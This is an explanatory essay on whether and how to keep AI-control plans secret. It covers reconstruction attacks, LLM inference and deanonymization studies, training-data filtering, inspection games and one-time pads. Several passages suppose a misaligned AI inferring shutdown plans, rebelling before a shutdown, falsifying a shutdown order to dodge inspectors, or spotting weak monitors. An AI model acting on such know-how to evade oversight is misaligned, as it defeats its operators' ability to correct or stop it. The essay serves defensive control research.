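The department also wants AI to help decide what is secret. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Lawrence reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which first determine how secret a piece of information is. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions. By 24 November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

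The case for replacing the present system is strong. Hundreds of officials make these decisions with outdated software and often get them wrong, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million printed pages. According to Feinberg's memo, faulty classification traps vital data and slows innovation. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that overclassification was a real problem and thought automation could reduce it. But he warned that AI could make mistakes faster and that an adversary might piece together a secret from many harmless-looking releases.

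Using one system for all these decisions would also tend to push mistakes in the same direction. When hundreds of officials make separate mistakes, a secret that one of them marks too low may be safe in another's files. If they all follow a single reference, they will all repeat any mistake it contains. An automated system might therefore make fewer mistakes than people do and still cause a larger loss. At an error rate of 1%, the backlog alone would contain 1.4 million wrongly marked pages. A misaligned AI in this role wouldn't need to break into a compartment if it could lower the classification of its contents. The department did not immediately tell Lawrence which models the trial would include.

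Even a correct confidentiality label works only if the software enforces it. In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft's assistant Copilot Chat let it summarise emails that users had marked confidential, although their organisations had set rules to prevent this. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and Microsoft traced it to an error in its code. TechInformed reports that a fix had reached most of the affected systems by 20 February, but Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected.

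The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) lists the incident as a breach of privacy. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to anything they weren't already allowed to see, according to TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. The emails were in users' own draft and sent folders, so the barrier between one employee and another apparently held, but the barrier between the confidential text and the AI failed. For most offices this was a minor embarrassment, and there is no sign that the assistant did anything with the emails except summarise them for the people who wrote them. An institution hiding a plan from an AI, however, would depend on that second barrier, which one coding error had disabled in many organisations at once.

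## Could an AI infer a plan it was never shown?

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign scientific journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their results were now classified. He wrote to Stalin to urge him to start work on a Soviet bomb. In 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project, the army recalled him from the front.

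The American *Physical Review* had agreed to hold back important results on nuclear fission for fear that Germany would use them, as the Slashdot user karvind relays in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*. This kept the results out of print, but their absence was conspicuous because physicists normally published what they found. According to Physics Today (1976), Leo Szilard's colleagues in Britain before the war found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien".

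Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme. If journals stop publishing on a subject 90% of the time when there is a programme and 10% of the time when there isn't, noticing the silence raises the reader's estimate to 50%. If journals often stopped for other reasons, say half the time when there was no programme, the same silence would raise the estimate only to about 17%.

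Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, so he knew which articles to expect. He could infer from their absence that a programme existed, but not how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union learned that partly from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. An AI that has never seen its operators' plan might likewise work out that they have one and still lack the details.

### Rebuilding a secret from totals

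Details can leak too if an institution releases enough figures about them. Suppose a laboratory keeps secret how many night shifts each of three technicians works, but its reports give totals for each pair. Ann and Ben worked 9 shifts, Ann and Cara 11, and Ben and Cara 8. Adding these totals counts everyone twice, so the three worked 28 ÷ 2 = 14 shifts altogether, and Cara worked 14 − 9 = 5. If each total could be wrong by one shift, a reader would still know that Cara worked between four and six.

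Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how far such errors can protect a database. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain their result for a database of n people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker knows everything else about these people and can ask how many members of any group have the value 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is a small fraction. The attack has three steps:

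1. Ask about every possible group. There are 2ⁿ of them.
2. Find a list of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within αn. There must be at least one, because the true list fits.
3. Use that list as the guess. It is wrong about at most 4αn people.

To see why, suppose the guess were wrong about more than 4αn people. It would then make more than 2αn mistakes of one kind, say a 0 where the truth is 1. The attacker asked about the group made up of exactly those people, and for that group the true count and the guess's count differ by more than 2αn. But the true count is within αn of the answer the attacker received, and so is the guess's count, or the guess would have failed step 2. The two counts therefore can't differ by more than 2αn, which is a contradiction. So even if answers are wrong by up to 5% of the database, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

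For 100 people, however, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, which needs only about as many random questions as there are people. It requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. For a database of 10,000 people, that means errors far smaller than 100. Cohen and colleagues quote the textbook rule that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated the danger on a large scale. It then protected its 2020 census figures with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise.

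Parts of a defence plan can be written as a list of 0s and 1s. For example, each of a company's 40 data halls either has a manual power switch or doesn't. Spending by month, by building and by contractor gives totals for overlapping groups of halls, and an AI that helps with the accounts might see all these totals. Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses the questions, whereas the AI would usually be limited to existing reports. Cohen and colleagues note that many kinds of question work if they are varied enough, but that a plain breakdown into separate categories is easier to protect. The AI could also use outside information. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, mention newspapers and labour statistics as sources available to an adversary with no access to the database.

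### What language models have inferred

Language models, the AIs behind chatbots, can infer a fact that their training data never states, even if nobody tells them to look for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave its distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away but never its real name. When the researchers asked what a code name stood for, the model named the right city 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again.

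A code name could fail to hide a project in the same way if enough memos mentioned the project's costs, deliveries and travel times. But the ability was unreliable. Models given only the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic rules could often state simple rules, such as "add 14", but struggled with more complicated ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and both models are now old, so the 56% probably understates what current systems can do.

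By 2026 researchers were testing what AI could infer from traces that real people had left. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an AI agent to work out who had written a set of posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent received a summary of each user's posts and could search the web. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess in most of the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

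Those users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most. A more realistic test used interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had described their past research. The researchers judged nine correct, though they couldn't be certain.

Success depended heavily on the number of traces. In another experiment, the researchers divided each person's comments about films on the discussion site Reddit into two sets, and an AI system tried to match the sets among 9,781 users. It answered only when confident enough for nine in ten of its answers to be right. It correctly matched 3.1% of the users whose two sets had one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more. Similarly, fifty stray invoices could reveal far more about a plan than one. Lermen and colleagues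 add that the AI relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. Its main advantage was that it could follow them up cheaply for thousands of people.

Predicting what people will do next is harder to test. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, leaves out questions that were already open before a model's training data ended, because the data might contain clues to the answer. Without this precaution, recent models can seem substantially better at forecasting than they are, because they may be recalling some of what they appear to predict.

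### Removing a topic from training data

A developer could try to keep an AI from piecing together scattered hints by removing the whole subject from its training data. Researchers have mostly tried this with medicine and biology, but a developer could also remove published work on containing AI.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on the rest. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models did much worse on the filtered subject but no worse on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word-sized pieces) of relevant text. But they could answer questions on the subject when given a passage containing the answer. This matters more for a secrecy defence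 than resistance to retraining, because an AI that knows nothing about containment could still use a containment memo it found in somebody's email.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data token by token. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

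Scraps of text are hard to remove completely. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short passages in documents otherwise in English. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. If 10,000 documents discussed a subject, such a filter would miss about 200 of them and remove more than 12,000 harmless ones.

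Even a perfect filter can't remove what an AI can work out from the rest of its training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without a check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with at once. They then showed the models other games up to the first check. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move highest in 65 to 68% of games, almost as often as models that had trained on checks (68 to 71%). The models trained without checks were worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones. They were tested on pairs of similar positions with two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. They preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 to 78% of cases, compared with 93 to 97% for the models trained on checks.

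Models that had missed a subject could also learn it quickly later. One that had seen very little of the programming language Rust closed half the gap with an ordinary model using 2.1% of the text the ordinary model had needed to reach that level. But when Marosi and Antal scrambled which chess moves counted as correct replies to a check, models with general chess training needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. The two rules were about equally hard for models starting from nothing. General knowledge seems to help most with things that follow a familiar pattern, so an AI could probably guess a conventional plan more easily than an arbitrary one.

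Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that the effects of removing training data were also easy to reverse in AIs that analyse proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models lost more. But retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80 of computing. Larger models needed a greater share of their original training to recover, whereas in Rathi and Radford's work they needed a smaller share. *DETER* (2026) instead explores using the unwanted material during training to make the subject harder to learn later. Retraining requires suitable data, and the best source for a secret plan would be the institution's own records. Removing work on containment from the original training data would therefore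 achieve little if the developer later trained the AI on its staff's email.

### Where inference fails

If two people agree on something during a walk and never write it down, mention it again or act on it, the AI has no evidence of the agreement and can only guess from what it knows about people like them.

An AI that infers a plan from traces also can't be certain it is right. If it is 70% sure its operators will shut it down on Sunday, rebelling on Saturday is a serious risk, because it may reveal itself when no shutdown was coming. But this uncertainty protects the operators less if the AI can quietly prepare for several possibilities at once.

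Reconstruction can still work when operators add a good deal of noise or many decoys to confuse the AI. Cohen and colleagues report that an attacker can efficiently rebuild most of a database if 75% of the answers are accurate, even if the others are badly wrong. With far more computing, 51% is enough. Leaving out records works better. If a statistician calculates every figure from the same randomly chosen half of the people, nobody can reconstruct the other half's secrets from the figures, though the people in the chosen half are still exposed.

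Decoys can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about dangerous biology to filtered training data, hoping to suppress the models' knowledge further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the subject, perhaps by making them familiar with its concepts. A fake shutdown plan might similarly teach an AI how its operators think about shutdowns, and might confuse the staff who have to carry out the real one.

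An AI cannot infer the outcome of a fair random choice that nobody has made yet, however intelligent it is. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, between a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Even a model that knew the exact bias could not predict the next flip with certainty.

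Suppose a laboratory rolls a fair 20-sided die every morning and inspects its AI's activity whenever the die shows 20. An AI that knows this procedure can still predict only a 5% chance of an inspection tomorrow. If it misbehaves for 30 days, it has a 79% chance of facing at least one inspection (1 − 0.95³⁰). The die should be physical, because an AI with access to the laboratory's computers might read or alter a computer-generated number. Staff should also act soon after the roll, because sending for the inspectors creates new traces that the AI might detect.

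### Which parts of a plan leave traces

A laboratory that wants to be able to cut the power to a data hall by hand must buy a switch, pay an electrician to fit it, keep someone on duty to use it, and run drills that interrupt the hall's work. Most of this will appear in budgets, contracts, staff rotas and calendars. Even if staff keep the purpose out of those records, an AI that handles them could probably guess it.

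Other parts of the plan need no money or equipment. The director can decide privately how serious a warning must be before she orders a shutdown, and can agree with the night shift in person on a phrase that proves an order is genuine. An AI's general knowledge would help it little in guessing an arbitrary phrase. The threshold is harder to keep secret if she uses it often, because the AI can gradually infer it from the record of which alarms she acted on.

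Changes in routine are especially revealing, as they were in the journals Flyorov read. If a laboratory installs switches only after its staff become worried about an AI, the AI could infer their worry from the purchase. If the laboratory instead fitted them in every hall from the beginning and held a drill every month whether or not anyone was concerned, the AI would learn that its operators can cut the power, but not whether they are about to.

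## Should plans for controlling AI be kept secret?

A laboratory gives up secrecy about its power switches when it installs them in every data hall and drills with them every month. Most people who work on controlling AI have also given up secrecy about their plans, often without much debate. They publish proposals in journals, on blogs and in company reports, where anyone can collect them as training data for later AIs. Bostrom's list of control methods has been public since 2014, several years before the first large language models.

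### Two arguments for silence

In *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (2025), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke defends two arguments that people who worry about how to control an AGI should not talk about the problem.

The argument from counter-productivity is that a misaligned AGI could use published work on control to defeat the defences it describes. For example, an AGI that has read how researchers detect deception knows what they look for. The argument from suspicion is that open discussion of control could make humanity look threatening to an AGI, which would make the AGI more dangerous to people. The first concern matters only if the defences would otherwise have worked, whereas suspicion could do harm even if every published plan were useless.

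Stenseke considers objections to both arguments and finds them unsuccessful. But he claims only that the arguments give *pro tanto* support to the policy, meaning each is a real reason for silence that other reasons could outweigh. After considering objections to the policy itself, he finds it inconclusive whether people should adopt it. He thinks the two arguments probably also apply to alignment research, though less directly, and he recommends topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy.

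The argument from suspicion depends on how much an AGI would learn from these discussions that it could not learn elsewhere. An AGI working in a company would notice the monitoring and the limits on its access. Its training data would also include the history of human warfare and a century of stories about robots that destroy humanity. If researchers stopped discussing their plans, they would remove only a small part of this evidence. They might also make matters worse, because an AI would have more reason for suspicion if it discovered a shutdown procedure its operators had denied having than if they had told it at the start.

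Even if an AI draws no conclusions about anybody from what it reads, a great deal of text about AIs turning on their makers might make it more likely to behave that way, because a language model learns by predicting text. This would be a reason to filter the training data, which a developer can do without asking anyone to stop writing. Filters miss some documents, but a policy of silence would also let some through, since it works only if nearly everyone follows it. People who don't worry about controlling AI have no reason to follow it, so public discussion would carry on without the people most concerned about the risks.

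### When would a published plan make a difference?

The main objection to the counter-productivity argument is that keeping a plan secret matters only for a narrow range of AIs. The AI must be misaligned, and it must be able to do serious damage if it knows the plan but unable to do similar damage if it doesn't.

Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale. An AI at level 60 can defeat a certain defence if it knows how the defence works, and an AI at level 80 can defeat it without knowing. Secrecy makes a difference only between 60 and 80. If capabilities grow by 20 points a year, AIs take a year to cross that range, or six months if growth is twice as fast. Since a misaligned AI might act as soon as it could win, secrecy could delay it by that long, giving developers more time to discover the misalignment or improve the defence. People who expect slow progress therefore have more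 reason to value secrecy than people who expect an AI to cross the range in a few weeks.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent months examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A window that would have lasted a year at the old pace would now last about six months, or somewhere between four and nine. This conversion is rough because METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and escaping human control isn't a well-specified task.

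The window's width in points depends on the defence. The window may be very wide for a defence that relies on a hidden alarm, because the alarm is useless against an AI that knows where it is. If a defence works equally well against an adversary that knows how it works, the window has no width, and developers gain nothing by keeping the defence secret. They can therefore respond to the counter-productivity argument by improving the design instead of hiding it.

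### The inspector and the ten files

A simple game shows how a defence can work against an opponent who has read the plan for it. An AI keeps ten files and wants to falsify one without an inspector noticing. Every night, the inspector draws a numbered ball from a bag to choose one file, then checks it against paper originals.

If the AI knows the rule but not which files will be drawn, the inspector has a 10% chance of catching it, whichever file it falsifies. If it also knows the draw, she never catches it. Keeping the draw secret therefore raises the chance of catching the AI from zero to 10%. Hiding the rule as well doesn't raise it further, because she would catch an AI that had never heard of the inspections just as often. Telling the AI the rule may even help, because the risk might deter it from falsifying a file.

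Even partial information about the draw can help the AI. If it learns only that tonight's file is not number 7, it can safely falsify number 7. It could learn this from a calendar entry that sends the inspector to a building where file 7 isn't kept, so she has to protect every hint about the draw as carefully as the draw itself.

An inspector who used a fixed rule, such as always checking the most recently changed file, might catch the AI more than 10% of the time until it learned the rule. After that, she would never catch it again, and she might take the clean results as proof that the inspections were working.

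Some files usually matter more than others, and a rule for choosing files at random can take this into account. Suppose the AI gains 5 points for falsifying the shutdown order, 1 point for falsifying any of the other nine files, and nothing if the inspector catches the falsification. If she checks one of the ten files, each with equal probability, the AI will falsify the shutdown order and can expect 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 points. If she always checks the shutdown order, the AI can falsify another file without risk and get 1 point.

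The inspector does best by making the AI indifferent between its options. Let q be the chance that she leaves the shutdown order unchecked on a given night. She then checks one of the other nine files at random, so each has a q/9 chance of inspection. The AI expects 5q points from the shutdown order and 1 − q/9 from any other file. These are equal when q = 9/46, or about 20%. The inspector should therefore check the shutdown order about 80% of the time and each of the other files about 2% of the time. The AI can then expect only about 0.98 points, whichever file it chooses. She could make these percentages public, because knowing them gives the AI no better option.

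### Kerckhoffs's principle

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for the same division between rule and draw in 1883, in his requirements for military ciphers. He wanted a cipher to protect messages even after the enemy had captured the equipment and learned the method. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share, should need to be secret. Many people have to know the method, and an army cannot easily replace it, whereas two correspondents can change a key whenever they like. Kerckhoffs also required that people be able to remember the key without written notes, which would let planners today keep it off their computers.

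In a plan for controlling AI, the method includes the rule for choosing inspections, the number of people who must approve a change and the existence of the power switches. The keys are the inspections drawn for tonight and the phrase that proves a shutdown order is genuine. Perhaps two people have to keep a draw secret for a few hours. Hundreds of staff would have to keep the method secret for years, and an AI could infer much of it from the traces it would leave in budgets and rotas.

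Testing an AI's alignment is harder to fit into this scheme than inspecting its files. Inspectors can accept good behaviour that comes from fear of inspection, but testers want to know what the AI would do if it thought nobody was checking. They can announce that one task in ten is a test, provided they keep secret which ones, but the secrecy is useless if the tests look artificial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, lists among the limitations of the company's misalignment assessment the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

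Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes a sound method exists. Cryptographers have ciphers that have withstood decades of public attempts to break them, while the methods for monitoring AI are new and have weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to remove. If a monitor regularly misses one kind of misbehaviour, changing a key won't help, and publishing the details could show a misaligned AI which misbehaviour would go unnoticed. This is where Stenseke's first argument is strongest. Security researchers who find a software flaw face a similar problem, and they commonly tell the owner privately and publish after the flaw is fixed. This works less well when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because the secrecy can then become permanent.

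### Private plans on the same computers

If researchers stopped publishing their plans, the public data used to train later AIs would be less likely to contain them. But an AI assistant in the researchers' office software could still read their drafts and messages. A control plan also depends on computers more than most plans do, since much of it is software. For example, someone has to write the code for a monitor and run it on a computer.

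A strict secrecy defence would exclude AI from all this work, which would slow it down if AI does much of a laboratory's research. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed probably more than half of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to AI research. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of research in general. A company that bars AI from its control research but uses it for everything else would then work on control at half the possible speed, while its models improve at full speed. The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem because the German physicists it hid its work from weren't contributing to it, whereas AI is both a possible adversary and a large part of the workforce.

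Anthropic doesn't seem to be trying to hide its assessments from its models. Its August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the misalignment assessment, and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with a section on the monitoring's important limitations. This openness is reasonable if the monitoring is meant to work against a model that knows about it, and if an AI reviewer might notice mistakes that people had missed. A strict believer in the counter-productivity argument would still find it alarming.

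### Fewer critics and more power

Secrecy also excludes people, which is the main concern of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He used to think openness would make companies race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he has changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces.

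Kokotajlo guesses that laboratories typically announce an important new ability three to nine months after it first appears. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer than that, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or an order to stop. A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AGI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AGI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

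The AGI, which is the possible adversary, would know about the secret project because it would be working on it, perhaps helping to improve its own security. Nearly everyone else would not know that the system existed, including most of the scientists who could have spotted a flaw in the safety argument.

Adding people makes a secret more likely to leak, but by the same arithmetic it makes a mistake more likely to be noticed. Suppose a safety argument contains a serious mistake, and each expert who studies it has a 1% chance of noticing. With 30 experts, the chance that at least one notices is about 26%. With 300, it is about 95%. The real gain would be smaller because experts who share the same training tend to miss the same mistakes, but outsiders are probably less alike than a few dozen colleagues in one building. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much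 brainpower to the problem.

Kokotajlo also worries that if the secret project succeeded and its AGI did what it was told, the people instructing it could use it to take over the government. Less dramatically, they might ask it how to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken. Normally a whistle-blower might stop them, but he expects the project's leaders to guard against this by bringing in the US president early and presenting the secrecy as protection against China, so that the president would regard a whistle-blower as a traitor.

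Secrecy might not keep out foreign spies. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress, partly because its managers feared losing their funding, but the Soviet Union still found out about it. He expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project in much the same way. If he is right, publishing a safety argument would give the public a lot of new information but reveal little to foreign intelligence services.

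Kokotajlo doesn't want complete openness. Companies would keep their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, away from terrorists. But they would tell the public what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case, their argument that those systems are not endangering anyone. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. These proposals are tentative, and Kokotajlo says he is more confident in his diagnosis of the problem than in any particular remedy.

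One commenter on the essay replied that publicity would do little to spread power, because whoever sets the AGI's goals will hold the power anyway, and there is no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into one set of goals. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hopes about democracy, but it does not affect his point about finding mistakes, since an outsider can find a flaw in a safety case without having any say in the AGI's goals.

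A rough calculation can weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of secrecy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned AI spends time in the window where secrecy matters, and that knowing the plan would then make it 30 percentage points more likely to win. Publishing the plan adds 5% × 30, or 1.5 percentage points, to the risk of disaster. Publishing is still the better choice if open criticism and faster research reduce the risk by more than that. Both inputs are invented, and raising the first to 50% would raise the threshold to 15 points, which is much harder to meet. But a better understanding of alignment also helps against AIs outside the window, including those too capable for secrecy to stop.

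### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outside critics can find mistakes a company has missed, but that much depends on what the company lets them see. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. The reviewers found that Anthropic had made the minor mistake of counting a missing answer as a "no", and they thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. They would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on its own evidence, but they accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. Anthropic then prepared to revise the published report.

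In October METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's next report, about the risk that a misaligned model could do great harm. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes.

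Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. There may have been a good reason to withhold the examples. If they showed how a model's misbehaviour had gone unnoticed, a later model could learn from them. But that is a reason to withhold the details, not the fact that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, which METR's review disclosed without printing the examples.

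This solution depends on the terms reviewers work under. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known about the review. For a deeper investigation published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on redacted information.

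METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material might help other developers make faster progress. That explanation concerns competitors and doesn't address what a misaligned AI might do with the information. The redactions may still make people safer if they slow down a less careful rival, but they also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

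The public and private versions of the August report also differed on the pace of AI progress. Brinsa reports that the public version described the acceleration of research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement left out the most important doubt, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

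Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts some redactions in return, but wants Congress to demand the full version. Legislators could then check whether the redactions were justified without revealing the details to competitors. They would have to be careful where they read it, since a secret report in a congressional office would still be stored on a computer, where an AI might be able to read it.

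A developer can measure how much its safety depends on such secrets by testing a defence against two equally skilled teams of attackers and giving only one of them the full documentation. If the informed team does no better, the developer can publish the design and benefit from the criticism. If the informed team does much better, the difference is an estimate of how much a leak would weaken the defence, and the developer should keep the design private while trying to replace it with one that doesn't depend on secrecy.

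## Which limits would bind even a superintelligent attacker?

A safeguard whose design can be public has to depend on something an attacker cannot change by being clever. Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND look for such foundations in mathematics and physics. In a 2025 paper, they hypothesize that people can build useful safeguards even against a superintelligence, though they say this still needs testing. They think even an imperfect safeguard is worth having if it makes an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, because people then have time to respond.

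The method used here comes from security engineering, which breaks a safeguard down into parts. A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher. A protocol sets out how to use the primitives together, and practices are the everyday rules that keep the protocol workable, such as how often staff change a key. Engineers then judge the whole design against a threat model. A system can fail in any of these parts, so a perfect primitive isn't enough to make it safe.

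The proposed limits on a superintelligent attacker concern computation, information and the physical world. A computer can perform only so many operations with the time and energy it has. Reasoning cannot extract information from data that doesn't contain it. A program cannot throw a manual power switch without a machine or a person to move the handle.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Cryptographers traditionally call the sender of a message Alice and the receiver Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater add AIvan, an AI that tries to intercept the message, and assume it can do more and more.

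At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. They add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, so AIvan can't pick up stray signals from their equipment. They also switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random and as long as the message.

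The scenario is useful for planning a defence because each control is matched to a stated threat, so engineers can see what they lose by leaving one out. It is weaker as evidence about superintelligence, because Vermeer and Heitzenrater chose both AIvan's abilities and the defences against them, and a real attacker might have an ability that nobody thought to list. Alice and Bob also trust each other, know they have an enemy and have only one message to protect.

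### Why intelligence doesn't help against a one-time pad

Suppose Alice runs an AI laboratory and wants to tell Bob which of 15 data halls to shut down. Four binary digits, or bits, are enough. Hall 4 is 0100, and 0000 means do nothing. Alice and Bob tossed a coin four times last week, and each kept a copy of the result, 1110. Alice compares the message with this key one bit at a time, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.

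| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Message (hall 4) | 0100 |
| Key | 1110 |
| Ciphertext, which Alice sends | 1010 |

Bob compares 1010 with the key in the same way and gets 0100 back.

AIvan intercepts 1010 and can try all 16 keys instantly. The key 1110 gives hall 4, but 1101 gives hall 7, 1010 gives "do nothing", and each of the others gives a different hall. The coin made all 16 keys equally likely, so this ciphertext was equally likely whatever the order was. If AIvan gave hall 4 a 30% chance beforehand, it has no reason to change that estimate now. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved the same for messages of any length.

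AIvan's 30% might be a good guess, based on what it knows about Alice. The proof guarantees only that intercepting the message tells AIvan nothing new except that Alice sent one, when she sent it and how long it was. She can hide even that by sending four bits every night, usually the four that mean "do nothing".

The proof also assumes that the key is random, that nobody else has a copy and that Alice and Bob use it only once. Soviet officials broke the last condition during the Second World War by issuing some pages of key twice. When two messages share a key, a codebreaker can combine them so that the key cancels out, leaving the difference between the messages. American codebreakers noticed the repetition and read parts of many Soviet messages, which helped to expose Klaus Fuchs as a spy. The randomness condition could fail if AIvan's new physics let AIvan predict the output of the device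 that produced the key.

Delivering the key is a bigger problem for most institutions. A key sent over a network is only as safe as whatever protects it on the way, so somebody has to carry it by hand. Encrypting a gigabyte of files takes a gigabyte of key. If 200 organisations all want to talk to each other privately, each of the 19,900 pairs needs its own supply of key.

The pad also does not protect the people and devices at each end. If an AI assistant helped Alice draft the order, that AI has already read it. If AIvan controls the computer that generated the key, AIvan has the key too.

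The pad doesn't protect the order's integrity either. If AIvan changes the last bit of 1010, Bob decodes 0101 and shuts down hall 5. Alice and Bob can prevent this by replacing the four-bit key with a list. For each night, the list gives a different random six-digit number for every possible order, and Alice sends the number next to the one she wants. AIvan can't tell what the number means, and it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number for a particular false order. If it guesses wrong, Bob learns that someone is interfering. A list for a year needs 5,840 numbers, which two people could produce in about eight hours by throwing six ten-sided dice every five seconds and writing down the results.

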